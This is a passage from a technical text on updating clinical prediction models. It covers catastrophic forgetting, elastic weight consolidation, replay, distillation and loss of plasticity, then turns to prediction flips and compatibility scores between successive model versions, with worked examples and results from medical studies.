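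Suppose part of a network for finding lung nodules calculates the score w₁ × spot + w₂ × streak, where each feature is 1 if it appears in the image and 0 if not. On the old scanner, a bright spot means a nodule and streaks never occur, so training has set w₁ to 1 and left w₂ at 0. A new scanner sometimes produces false spots, always with a streak, which should score 0. Training only on these false spots lowers both weights equally, because both features are present, until w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. The false spots now score 0, but a real nodule on the old scanner scores only 0.5, down from 1.

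Weights of 1 and −1 would have been right for both scanners, so the old and new knowledge did not conflict, and the network had enough parameters for both. Training stopped at the first solution it reached for the new images. If the update had mixed images from both scanners, it would have arrived at 1 and −1. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that large networks also forget when they learn tasks one after another, but not when training interleaves data from all of them.

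The damage can go beyond a lower score. *BBR-Net* (2026) describes networks that outline the heart's chambers in ultrasound images. After ordinary further training on a second dataset, the networks produced fragmented outlines that no longer fitted together anatomically.

### Measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting, researchers test the network on every task after each stage of training. These are invented AUROCs for a model trained at three hospitals in turn.

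| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training at A | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| After training at B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| After training at C | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Mendez, Maier and Emmert (2026), in *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning*, give the usual measure. For each earlier task, it is the best score so far minus the current score:

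forgetting = best earlier score − current score

At the end, forgetting is 0.85 − 0.77 = 0.08 at hospital A and 0.86 − 0.82 = 0.04 at hospital B, an average of 0.06. Backward transfer, a related measure, is the final score on a task minus the score right after training on it. It is −0.05 for hospital A and −0.04 for hospital B. Backward transfer can also be positive, because later training sometimes helps with earlier patients. For example, training at hospital B at first raised the score at hospital A from 0.82 to 0.85.

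*A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) measures plasticity using the diagonal of the same table. Those scores (0.82, 0.86 and 0.84) show how well the model learned each hospital's data when the data were new. A forgetting score means little without them, since a locked model never forgets anything.

Average accuracy can also hide which patients an update harms most. If 1% of patients have a rare disease, an update that makes the model miss every case lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a small improvement on common diseases would offset that. Doctors who saw only the overall accuracy would have no reason to stop trusting the model on the rare disease.

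Forgetting is most likely to harm patients with rare diseases, because few of them appear in the new data and the model's errors on their cases hardly affect the loss. The same is true of patients at a small hospital, or those examined on an old scanner that most hospitals in the group have replaced. A team can notice the harm only if it keeps a separate test set for each of these patient populations.

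### Penalties on changing important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new patients, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢ* is its value before the update. Fᵢ is the importance of that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. To estimate Fᵢ, the team calculates the slope of the loss for each old patient, squares it and takes the average. Near the old optimum, Fᵢ approximates how sharply the old loss curves upwards as the weight changes.

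Suppose a network has two weights, both 0 after the old training. Their importances, F₁ and F₂, are 10 and 0.1, and λ is 1. The new loss is ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², so training on the new patients' data alone would move both weights to 1. With the penalty added, the total loss is lowest where θᵢ = 1/(1 + Fᵢ). The first weight therefore moves to 1/11, or about 0.09, and the second to 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

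| Update | Weights | Increase in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| No penalty | 1, 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal penalty of 5.05 on each weight | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| EWC | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

EWC does better on both tasks than a penalty of the same average strength applied equally to all weights, because it more strongly protects the weights that matter most to the earlier task. The calculation is the same as in the Bayesian update of the weight on lactate, with importance in place of 1/V and λ in place of the forgetting factor ξ.

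In this example, the penalty matches the old loss exactly, so EWC finds the same weights as training on all the patients together. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old loss. The curvature estimate is accurate only near the old weights, and a large update may move far from them. EWC also treats each weight separately. If two features always occurred together in the old patients, only the sum of their weights mattered. EWC would still penalize raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount, even though this would not change the predictions for those patients.

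Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of them but kept the network from learning the new task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new task and retained the earlier ones. They also trained networks on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. The total stayed below 1 out of 10 with ordinary training, but with EWC the networks learned to play several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and again found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

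EWC has performed less well in medical tests. One reason may be that shuffled digits are an easy case, since a large network can use different early weights for each way of shuffling the pixels. Data from two hospitals or scanners are more likely to require the same weights with slightly different values. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a review from another field, cites a broad comparison in which penalties of this kind failed as tasks became less alike.

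### Replaying stored cases

Replay mixes stored cases from earlier training into each update, so the loss also covers earlier patients. In the nodule example, a few stored images of real nodules from the old scanner would be enough to move the weights to 1 and −1. In practice, the memory is small, and the choice of cases to store matters a great deal.

*Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* (Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues, 2021) describes a 128-image memory designed for hospitals that change scanners. Each new image replaces the stored image most similar to it in style, meaning texture and contrast rather than anatomy. Images from a new scanner therefore soon start to replace one another and leave those from earlier scanners in place.

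In the simplest alternative, each new image replaces a stored image chosen at random. An old image survives each replacement with probability 127/128, so its chance of surviving 479 images from a new scanner is about 2%. Only about three of the 128 original images would remain.

The researchers tested their method on outlining parts of the heart in MRI scans. They trained a network on images from one manufacturer's scanners (A), then fed it a stream of images that gradually shifted to those from three other manufacturers' scanners (B, C and D). The network received no information about which scanner an image came from. The results are Dice scores, which measure how closely the network's outline overlaps an expert's, with 1 being a perfect match.

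| Training | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A only, then locked | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.763 |
| Further training, no protection | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| EWC | 0.786 | 0.738 | 0.792 | 0.850 |
| Replay, random replacement | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.847 |
| Replay, dynamic memory | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| All data at once | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.852 |

Unprotected training left the network worse on scanner B than the locked version, which had never trained on scanner B's images. The stream included 720 images from scanner B, followed by nearly 3,000 from scanners C and D. Dynamic memory prevented this loss but did no better on scanner B than the locked version. Almost all the benefit of updating came from scanner D. EWC was only slightly better than no protection.

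The second test was finding lung nodules in CT images from four groups of scanners, measured by average precision, which rewards finding nodules without raising false alarms. Averaged over the four groups, the locked model scored 0.42 and unprotected training scored 0.53. Random replacement scored 0.57, as did a version of dynamic memory that sorts images into style groups and reserves space for each. Training on all the data at once scored 0.59.

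In the CT test, choosing images by style had no clear advantage over choosing them at random. Comparisons for single scanner groups are even less reliable, because two of the groups had only 26 and 18 test images. Perkonigg and colleagues repeated the training five times but tested on the same images each time, so the ranges they report don't include the uncertainty from having so few test images.

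The last CT group also had smaller nodules, averaging 6.0 mm in diameter instead of 8.3 mm. The memory compares the style of images, so by design it could not detect this change in the patients. A memory organized by scanner style also gives no special protection to a rare disease that appears on every scanner.

Other methods choose which stored cases to replay based on how the coming update would affect them. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) describes one that replays the cases whose loss would increase most. In Perkonigg and colleagues' comparison, this method performed about as well as dynamic memory, but it needed a record of which scanner each image came from.

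Replay can also preserve mistakes. According to *BBR-Net*, replay does not guarantee retention and may even amplify errors if the network's stored representations are poor. If a stored case from 2020 had an outcome that a new treatment would now prevent, the model keeps learning the old risk from it. A team can look through the memory and delete such outdated cases, which gives replay a practical advantage over EWC. EWC's importances belong to weights, not patients, so nobody can remove the influence of one treatment era from them.

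### Distillation from the old model

Distillation uses the old model as a second teacher. Before the update, the old model predicts a risk for every new patient. The network then learns from both the recorded outcomes and these predictions:

loss = error against the outcome + λ × error against the old prediction

With cross-entropy, the usual loss, this has the same effect as training on a blended target, (y + λ × old prediction)/(1 + λ). Suppose λ is 1 and the old model gives a patient a 20% risk of death. The target is then 0.6 if the patient dies and 0.1 if the patient survives.

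Distillation needs no stored patient records, which is useful where privacy rules are strict. But it preserves the old model's errors. If 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% now die, their average training target is 30%, so the updated model still underestimates their risk by 10 percentage points. To reduce this error, a team can lower λ or recalibrate the model afterwards. Researchers have used distillation to counter calibration drift in models for colorectal, lung, breast and prostate cancer, where it did at least as well as the other updating methods they tried.

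A second weakness concerns rare diseases. The old model's predictions cover only the patients in the new data. If none of them has a certain disease, the updated model has no old predictions for cases of that disease to learn from, and the protection is at best indirect.

### Separate parameters for each task

Freezing old weights is the surest way to preserve them. Some methods add new units to the network for each task, while others add small trainable layers, called adapters, between the frozen ones. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of continual-learning methods on biomedical text, includes an adapter method that freezes all the original parameters. The network's outputs on an old task can't change if it still uses only the old, frozen parameters for that task.

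The system then has to select the right set of parameters for each patient. This is easy if each hospital has its own set, but hard if the patients change gradually, because no date separates the old task from the new one. Scanner records are not a reliable guide either. Perkonigg and colleagues point out that the settings stored with an image don't map directly onto how it looks.

Separation also prevents training on one group from improving results on another. Perkonigg and colleagues trained a separate model for each scanner group in the CT test. On the first two groups, these models scored 0.65 and 0.44, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for the single network with dynamic memory. On the last and most unusual group, the separate model did better (0.45 compared with 0.36).

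A team can do something similar without a neural network. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, predicted acute kidney injury in the records of 141,696 patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center from 2010 to 2017. They kept a model trained on old data, trained a second one on new data, and combined the two predictions with a logistic regression. Both models are gradient boosting machines, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The combination consistently did better than refitted models. It works even with little new data, because the regression can give the new model a small weight until its predictions improve.

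### Training one model at several hospitals

Most medical tests of these methods update a model with data from new places rather than from later periods. Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, trained a network to predict sepsis four hours ahead in intensive care. The data came from 104,322 patients in four American hospital systems. They trained the network first on data from San Diego, then from two hospitals in Atlanta, and finally from Boston.

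Their method combines a penalty like EWC's with a form of replay. After training the network at the first hospital, they froze its first layer. Each hospital then stored this layer's outputs for a random sample of its patients and passed these outputs to the next hospital in place of the patients' records.

With ordinary further training, the AUROC at the second hospital fell from 0.93 to 0.90 by the end of the sequence, but with protection it stayed at 0.93. The difference was clearer in the alerts. The researchers fixed a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases in San Diego after the first stage, when 37.3% of alerts there were correct. After the last stage, 31.3% of alerts were correct with ordinary training and 39.3% with protection. Ordinary training therefore produced about 220 false alarms for every 100 correct alerts, compared with about 155 with protection.

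A shifted risk scale can't fully explain the loss, because the model caught fewer cases than before. If ordinary training had only raised everyone's predicted risk, the model would have caught more cases as well as producing more false alarms. Its ranking of patients must therefore have become worse, and a new intercept would not have repaired that.

King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) report a more recent and less favorable comparison in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*. They trained networks on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and then on records from one of four regions of the United States. Three of the four prediction tasks can be scored with AUROC: death in hospital, death within the next 24 hours, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. The fourth was the remaining length of stay. The memory held 500 or 3,500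 cases, depending on the task. Each figure in the table averages the scores in Boston and in the new region, and then averages those results over the four regions.

| Method | Death in hospital | Death within 24 hours | 25 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.849 | 0.812 | 0.667 |
| EWC | 0.853 | 0.817 | 0.670 |
| Replay | 0.863 | 0.810 | 0.723 |
| Replay, each stored case once per pass | 0.864 | 0.797 | 0.730 |
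| That replay plus EWC | 0.866 | 0.821 | 0.732 |

Among these three tasks, replay made a large difference only for the 25 conditions, and EWC alone again did little. Both helped more with length of stay, which was measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement with the true answers and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.07 without protection, 0.16 with EWC and 0.19 with replay, still far below the 0.33 that the networks had reached in Boston before training moved on. For death within 24 hours, replay did not help on average, and in the Northeast it lowered the score from 0.864 to 0.839. A likely cause is overfitting to the stored cases. Ordinary replay gives the small memory as much weight as all the new patients, so the network trains on the same few cases repeatedly. King and colleagues therefore tried using each stored case only once per pass, but the average score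 for this task fell further.

Each score combines performance on the old hospital and the new region, so the table can't show how much of a gain comes from retention rather than better learning. The hospitals also seem to have recorded diagnoses differently. Coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, appeared in 32% of the Boston stays but only 1% to 4% of those elsewhere. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a network correctly learning how another region records diagnoses.

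*HCLmNet* (Bappi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gain. Its network predicts lung cancer survival from scans, DNA and clinical records, and combines EWC with three kinds of replay. With these protections, the C-index rose from 0.76 to 0.84 and the average error in survival time fell from 189 to 140 days. Forgetting was 0.08, which is not obviously low, since unprotected training in the heart MRI test had a backward transfer of only −0.018, although the measures and tasks differ. Better retention may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

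### Privacy, artificial tasks and retraining on everything

Replay has the best record in these tests, but it also conflicts most directly with privacy rules. *Continual learning in medical image analysis* (Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) notes that such rules may allow access to earlier data only for a short period or forbid it. Perkonigg and colleagues list privacy among the limits of their method, and King and colleagues say that all the methods they tested required moving some patient data between clinics.

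EWC can avoid this requirement if the first hospital calculates the importances itself and sends only those and the weights. For replay, *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes work that stores synthetic images, or typical patterns of features, instead of real cases. Amrollahi and colleagues store a layer's outputs for a similar purpose. These contain no names or raw measurements, but the next hospital also receives the layer that produced them. If the layer has many units, someone might be able to reconstruct a patient's blood test results from the outputs, so a hospital should test for this before treating them as anonymous.

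These experiments also separate tasks more sharply than hospitals do. A typical benchmark trains a model on one dataset and then on another, without returning to the first. In a hospital, old scanners stay in use for years alongside new ones, and most of this month's patients resemble last month's. Training on new data therefore has much the same effect as replay, because many of the new cases resemble earlier ones. The benchmarks probably overstate forgetting for common types of patients as a result. They may be more realistic for rare diseases, which can disappear from the data for months.

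Some medical studies are even further from the problem of updating a deployed model. *Nested Continual Learning with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Progressive Alzheimer’s Disease Classification* trains a network on a constructed sequence of three classification tasks. The dataset had no patient identifiers, so images of the same person's brain could be in both the training and test data, which can inflate scores. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous diagnosis and prognosis by controlling the update process*, aim to stop a network from forgetting the early stages of a hospital stay while it learns the later ones. Their "old" and "new" data are different hours of the same stays. They report higher accuracy than EWC, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

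Keeping all the data and training a new network on them is much simpler, and is the strongest competitor to these methods. In the heart MRI test, this gave the best result on every scanner, with an average Dice score of 0.824, compared with 0.803 for dynamic memory and 0.786 for no protection. Part of the advantage came from longer training, because the new network could go through the images many times, while the other methods learned from images as they arrived in a stream. Even a memory of 1,024 images did not close the gap. In the CT test, retraining did better on two scanner groups and worse on the other two.

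Kumari and colleagues object that full retraining takes a lot of computing and storage. This matters for large imaging networks, but much less for models that use ordinary hospital records. Retraining the Perth admission model, which is not a large network, took about five minutes. A hospital that updates its own model usually still has its old records. If it can train on all of them, or on a long window when old outcomes no longer apply, it has little reason to accept the weaker protection of EWC or a small memory. Continual learning is most useful when the old data are unavailable, for example when a company sells a model to a hospital without the records behind it, or when a model moves between hospitals that can't share patient records.

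None of these methods checks whether the new data are correct, so a batch of wrong labels can damage a network that would otherwise have kept its old abilities. One safeguard is to examine each proposed change to the weights and block those that look unreliable. In tests on records from Oxford's hospitals, this let a network keep adapting even when some labels were wrong.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

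Long training can also cause the opposite failure, in which a network becomes less able to learn new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder. The networks were tested on each task right after training on it, so forgetting does not explain the decline.

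A second experiment is closer to how a hospital might update a model. A network learned to classify images from five classes, then five more at a time until there were 100. At every stage it trained on all the classes so far, which removed the usual cause of forgetting. At first, it did better than a new network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 classes its advantage had gone, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Keeping all the data therefore does not prevent this failure if training continues from the old weights.

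Many units in these networks had become almost inactive, and others redundant. This resembles entrenchment, in which a unit stuck near 0 or 1 hardly responds to errors. *FIRE* (2026) lists inactive units among the possible warning signs, along with growing weights and a loss of variety in the network's features. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit the new training data from those that fit it but predict poorly for new cases. A team that looked only at training error could easily miss the second form of the problem.

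Logistic regression is not at risk because its loss has a single lowest point, so training reaches the same weights from any starting weights. The exception is when too little data lets a weight grow without limit.

This failure does not seem to have been documented in a medical model, but the medical experiments on forgetting, with only two to four stages each, were too short to rule it out. Perkonigg and colleagues' results contain hints both for and against it. On the last MRI scanner, the network that had already trained on all the other scanners without protection scored 0.848, slightly better than a new network trained for that scanner alone (0.835). On the last CT group, it scored 0.37 and the new network scored 0.45, but the new network could train on its images repeatedly, so the gap may only reflect more training. A model updated every week would go through more than 500 updates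 in ten years, although each update would be a far smaller change than a switch to an entirely new task.

Dohare and colleagues found that some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimizer and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse. Penalizing large weights reduced it, as did adding small random changes to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* recommends keeping the training steps from becoming too small, or enlarging them again. A team with access to its old data can also periodically retrain from fresh weights.

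The most effective remedy in Dohare and colleagues' tests was continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. This may not be safe for a medical model, because a unit that responds only to a rare disease may be among the least used, and resetting it could erase the network's ability to recognize that disease.

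## When an update changes the prediction for the same patient

An update can flip many predictions without changing a model's accuracy. In the earlier example of two versions that are each right about 900 of 1,000 patients, the number of flips depends on how many errors the versions share. With only two categories, the versions disagree about a patient exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so:

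flips = old errors + new errors − 2 × shared errors

| Shared errors | Flips | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The row with 10 shared errors is what to expect if the two versions make their errors independently.

Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 patients from 90% to 92%. At least 20 predictions must flip, and up to 180 may. If 100 flip, 60 correct an error and 40 introduce one. A doctor who sees a flipped prediction should therefore expect the new version to be right only 60% of the time, compared with 92% across all patients. A team can count both kinds of flip by running the two versions on past patients with known outcomes, but nobody can tell which kind a new patient's flip is until the outcome is known.

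### Why equally accurate models disagree

Models with quite different weights can be equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose fever and a fast heart rate are both signs of infection and usually occur together. Of 1,000 patients, 900 have both signs or neither, 50 have only a fever and 50 have only a fast heart rate. Half the patients in each group of 50 are infected.

A model that relies on fever and a model that relies on heart rate make the same predictions for the 900 patients. If both are wrong about 50 of them, and each is also wrong about 50 of the other 100, then both are 90% accurate even though they disagree about those 100. The data give little reason to prefer either model, so sampling noise in the latest batch of patients could determine which one a refit produces.

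Flips are also common among patients near a decision threshold. If doctors act when the predicted risk reaches 20%, a change from 19% to 21% flips the prediction, while a change from 40% to 60% does not.

### Flips in a diabetes model

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) used about 11,300 weeks of glucose-sensor readings from four American datasets, covering 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children. A logistic regression predicted whether a week would be high-risk, meaning glucose would stay above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours on more than three occasions.

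The researchers divided each dataset into six chronological batches, with each child in only one batch. They compared four strategies: never retraining, retraining on the most recent batch, retraining on a roughly batch-sized random subset of all past data, and retraining on all past data. The last four columns of the table show the gap between two groups of children in the share of high-risk weeks that the model caught. Arbitrariness reflects how often models fitted to resampled versions of the same data disagree about the same week. AUROC and arbitrariness are given as ranges because the researchers ran a separate analysis for each grouping.

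| Strategy | AUROC | Arbitrariness | Sex gap | Age gap | Education gap | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Last batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Random subset | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Retraining on only the latest batch worked almost no better than never retraining. Both strategies use a single batch and differ only in how recent it is, so recent data seem to have had little extra value here. Batches were small, averaging about 21 children.

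The random subset was no larger than a batch but did better, probably because its weeks came from many more children. Weeks from the same child resemble one another, so they add less information than weeks from different children. If n weeks include m from each child and the correlation between a child's weeks is ρ, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent weeks. With an invented ρ of 0.3, a batch of 470 weeks from 21 children is equivalent to about 60 independent weeks, while 470 weeks from 100 children are equivalent to about 220.

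Bilionis and colleagues conclude that failing to update a model can reduce its accuracy. In these data, the benefit of updating seems to have come mostly from training on data from more children, not from keeping up with change. Using all past data instead of a subset didn't raise the AUROC but reduced arbitrariness, an improvement a team monitoring only the AUROC would miss.

The article also says that last-batch retraining consistently widened the gaps between groups. Its table only partly supports this, because last-batch retraining had the smallest gap between boys and girls.

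Between one retraining and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped, though much more disagreement was possible. Different models that were trained on all past data and performed almost equally well disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions. Successive models trained on all past data share most of it, which probably helps limit flips.

The share of individual children with unstable predictions is less certain. The researchers counted a child's predictions as unstable if self-consistency, the chance that two retrained models agree, fell below 0.75 at any stage. If a share p of the models predict high risk, this chance is p² + (1 − p)², so it falls below 0.75 once more than about 15% of the models differ from the majority. The average in the text is 31.9% of individuals, but the article's second table gives between 8.9% and 16.9% for every group. The table's figures for girls and boys are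 12.9% and 9.7%, and no average of these can reach 31.9%. The text and table may cover different strategies or average the datasets differently, but the article doesn't explain the discrepancy.

In the same table, 4.2% of older children had frequent flips, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. The rates were 5.2% for girls and 4.2% for boys, and 5.4% for children from lower-income households and 3.6% for those from higher-income ones. If each grouping splits the 496 children roughly in half, only the age difference is hard to explain by chance.

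### What flips cost clinicians

Doctors who use a model for months learn which of its predictions to trust. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a model that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. A doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors are now among elderly patients, for whom the doctor no longer checks the predictions.

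The researchers tested this problem in a game where online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could profit only by learning where the AI failed, for instance on blue squares. Someone who learned this perfectly would earn 3.2 cents a round on average.

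Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. The workers' scores improved if the update introduced no new errors, but if it moved the errors to other objects, they did worse than workers whose AI had never been updated. In the worst case, all the new errors fall where a worker has learned to trust the AI, and a worker who keeps the old habits earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round, even though the AI is more accurate.

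Scores recovered as workers learned the new pattern of errors, but the workers got feedback after every round. A doctor may wait weeks to learn a patient's outcome, or never learn it, and a medical model's errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares". The game shows that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how large the loss would be or how long it would last.

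Relearning is harder when nobody can explain the change. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for when experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. A doctor might enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses. A doctor who works at two hospitals could see this on a single day if each hospital has updated its copy of the model on local data. Hatherley warns that tired users may defer to the newer version because they assume it is better.

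Common explanation tools don't solve this problem, because they describe only how the current version reached its output. Hatherley suggests tools that explain the difference between versions, and "update cards" that list changes in performance, training data and known weaknesses. But explanations of a complex model are only approximate, and an update card describes the model in general rather than its prediction for a particular patient. Both also give doctors more to read.

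A simpler model makes the change easier to trace. In the invented formula for death in hospital, a refit that lowers the weight on lactate from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the risk of a 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 from 23% to 12%. The entire 0.8 fall in the log odds comes from lactate (0.2 × 4). Hatherley argues that, for this reason, interpretable models may often be the best choice. Even then, the doctor can see only which weight changed, not whether a new treatment or sampling noise changed it.

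Hospitals also have to decide which updates to announce. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that announcing every change would overload clinicians, while announcing none would leave them relying on outdated expectations. They propose tracking several measures of how well a system works and telling users when a change passes a set threshold, even if the system still meets its requirements. The choice of measures and thresholds depends on the case, but the measures should include the flip rate, since average accuracy can stay the same while predictions for individual patients flip.

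### Compatibility scores and their price in accuracy

Bansal and colleagues measure how many of the old model's correct predictions survive an update:

compatibility = patients both versions get right / patients the old version got right

In the example with 1,000 patients, compatibility is 1 if all the errors are shared and 800/900, or 0.89, if none are. Unlike the flip rate, it falls only when an update introduces errors. As with tests of retention, the outcomes should be recent, so that correctly dropping an outdated link doesn't lower the score.

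Ordinary training does not optimize for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital on 200 patients and then on 5,000, a 25-fold increase in data that few routine updates would match. Logistic regression's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility was only 0.40, meaning that the new version was right about only 40% of the patients the old one had got right. If the old version was right about at least half the patients, the new one must have been wrong about at least 30% of all patients. An update can thus rank patients better and still overturn many correct decisions at a fixed threshold. A neural network did better on both measures. Its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.84, and its compatibility was 0.76.

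To reduce new errors, the researchers add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = loss on all patients + λ × loss on patients the old version got right

With λ = 1, each of those patients counts double. This worked better than distillation from the old model. At first, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but reaching high compatibility could reduce performance substantially. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user. In tests on non-medical data, this improved the trade-off by amounts that varied widely between users. In a hospital, personalized versions could give two doctors different predictions for the same patient.

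A score that depends on a threshold is a poor fit for models that rank patients. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, instead compare pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who didn't. Their score, rank-based compatibility, is the share of the old version's correctly ranked pairs that the new version also ranks correctly. In their small example, an update raises the number of correctly ranked pairs from 26 to 28 out of 30 but gets one of the original 26 wrong, so the score is 25/26.

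The two AUROCs limit how low this score can be, just as two accuracies limit the number of flips:

lowest compatibility = (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC

If an update raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82, the score could still be as low as 0.775.

Ötles and colleagues added rank-based compatibility to the training loss of a model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They trained the original on data from 1,000 patients and the updates on data from 5,000 others. With equal weight on performance and compatibility, the compatibility score rose from 0.947 to 0.966, so the share of correct rankings lost in the update fell by about a third. The AUROC fell by 0.009, which was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so there could be no loss or a larger one than some hospitals would accept.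 The researchers split the patients at random, so the test involved no drift. Staying close to the old model may lower the AUROC more when the right predictions have changed.

The appropriate score depends on how doctors use the model. Recalibration with a positive slope preserves every ranking, so its rank-based compatibility is always 1. But if it raises a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 20%, an alert set at 15% will now go off. Ötles and colleagues recommend the threshold-based score for such alerts and the rank-based score where staff compare patients or the threshold varies. They did not test whether either score matches what clinicians notice.

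### Retraining in small steps

In *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024) limit how much a model's structure changes. At each update, they train many candidate models on all the data so far and keep those whose loss is at most (1 + α) times that of the best candidate. They do the same for each earlier stage. They then choose one candidate from each stage to minimize the total change from stage to stage, and deploy the last model in the sequence.

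Suppose the best weights for lactate at three stages are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.49. Always choosing the best model moves the weight by a total of 0.23. If models with weights of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.46 are almost as good, choosing them reduces the total movement to 0.03.

The researchers tested the method on records of 168,815 patients from a hospital system in Connecticut, where the models predicted death or discharge to hospice care. These are the results with α = 0.02, compared with always choosing the best candidate.

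| Model | Reduction in structural change | Relative loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 61% | 0.7% |
| Decision tree | 25% | 0.3% |
| Boosted trees | 25% | 0.03% |
| Neural network | 49% | −4.5% (a gain) |

The gain for the neural network is possible because the candidate that looks best on validation data may do worse on later patients.

The paper reports that, across these data and two non-medical datasets, stability improved by 30% on average for a 2% loss of predictive power. The 2% is the average loss at the loosest setting, α = 0.1, and comes mostly from one neural network that lost 15%. Without that network, the average loss is about 0.7%. At α = 0.05, the average loss was 0.6% and stability improved by 30%, compared with 31% at α = 0.1.

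But the 30% refers to the structure of the models, such as their weights or tree branches, and not to patients' predictions. It also describes changes within one planned sequence. The method plans a new sequence at each update, so users experience the change from the last model of one sequence to the last model of the next. In a test with boosted trees, these changes totaled only about 12% less over ten updates than with ordinary retraining. Bertsimas and colleagues found that models with similar structures often made similar predictions, but they don't report how many flips the method prevents, so a hospital would have to count those itself. The data also showed no obvious drift, which makes small steps less harmful than they would be after a new treatment.

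### Withholding predictions for unfamiliar patients

A system can also abstain, leaving a case to the clinician. Bilionis and colleagues measured how far each week's data lay from the most similar weeks in the training data, and withheld predictions for the least familiar weeks, up to a limit such as 5%. This generally improved performance and reduced instability in the remaining predictions, but not in every dataset or for every group. In one dataset, the AUROC hardly changed and one measure of fairness between age groups got worse.

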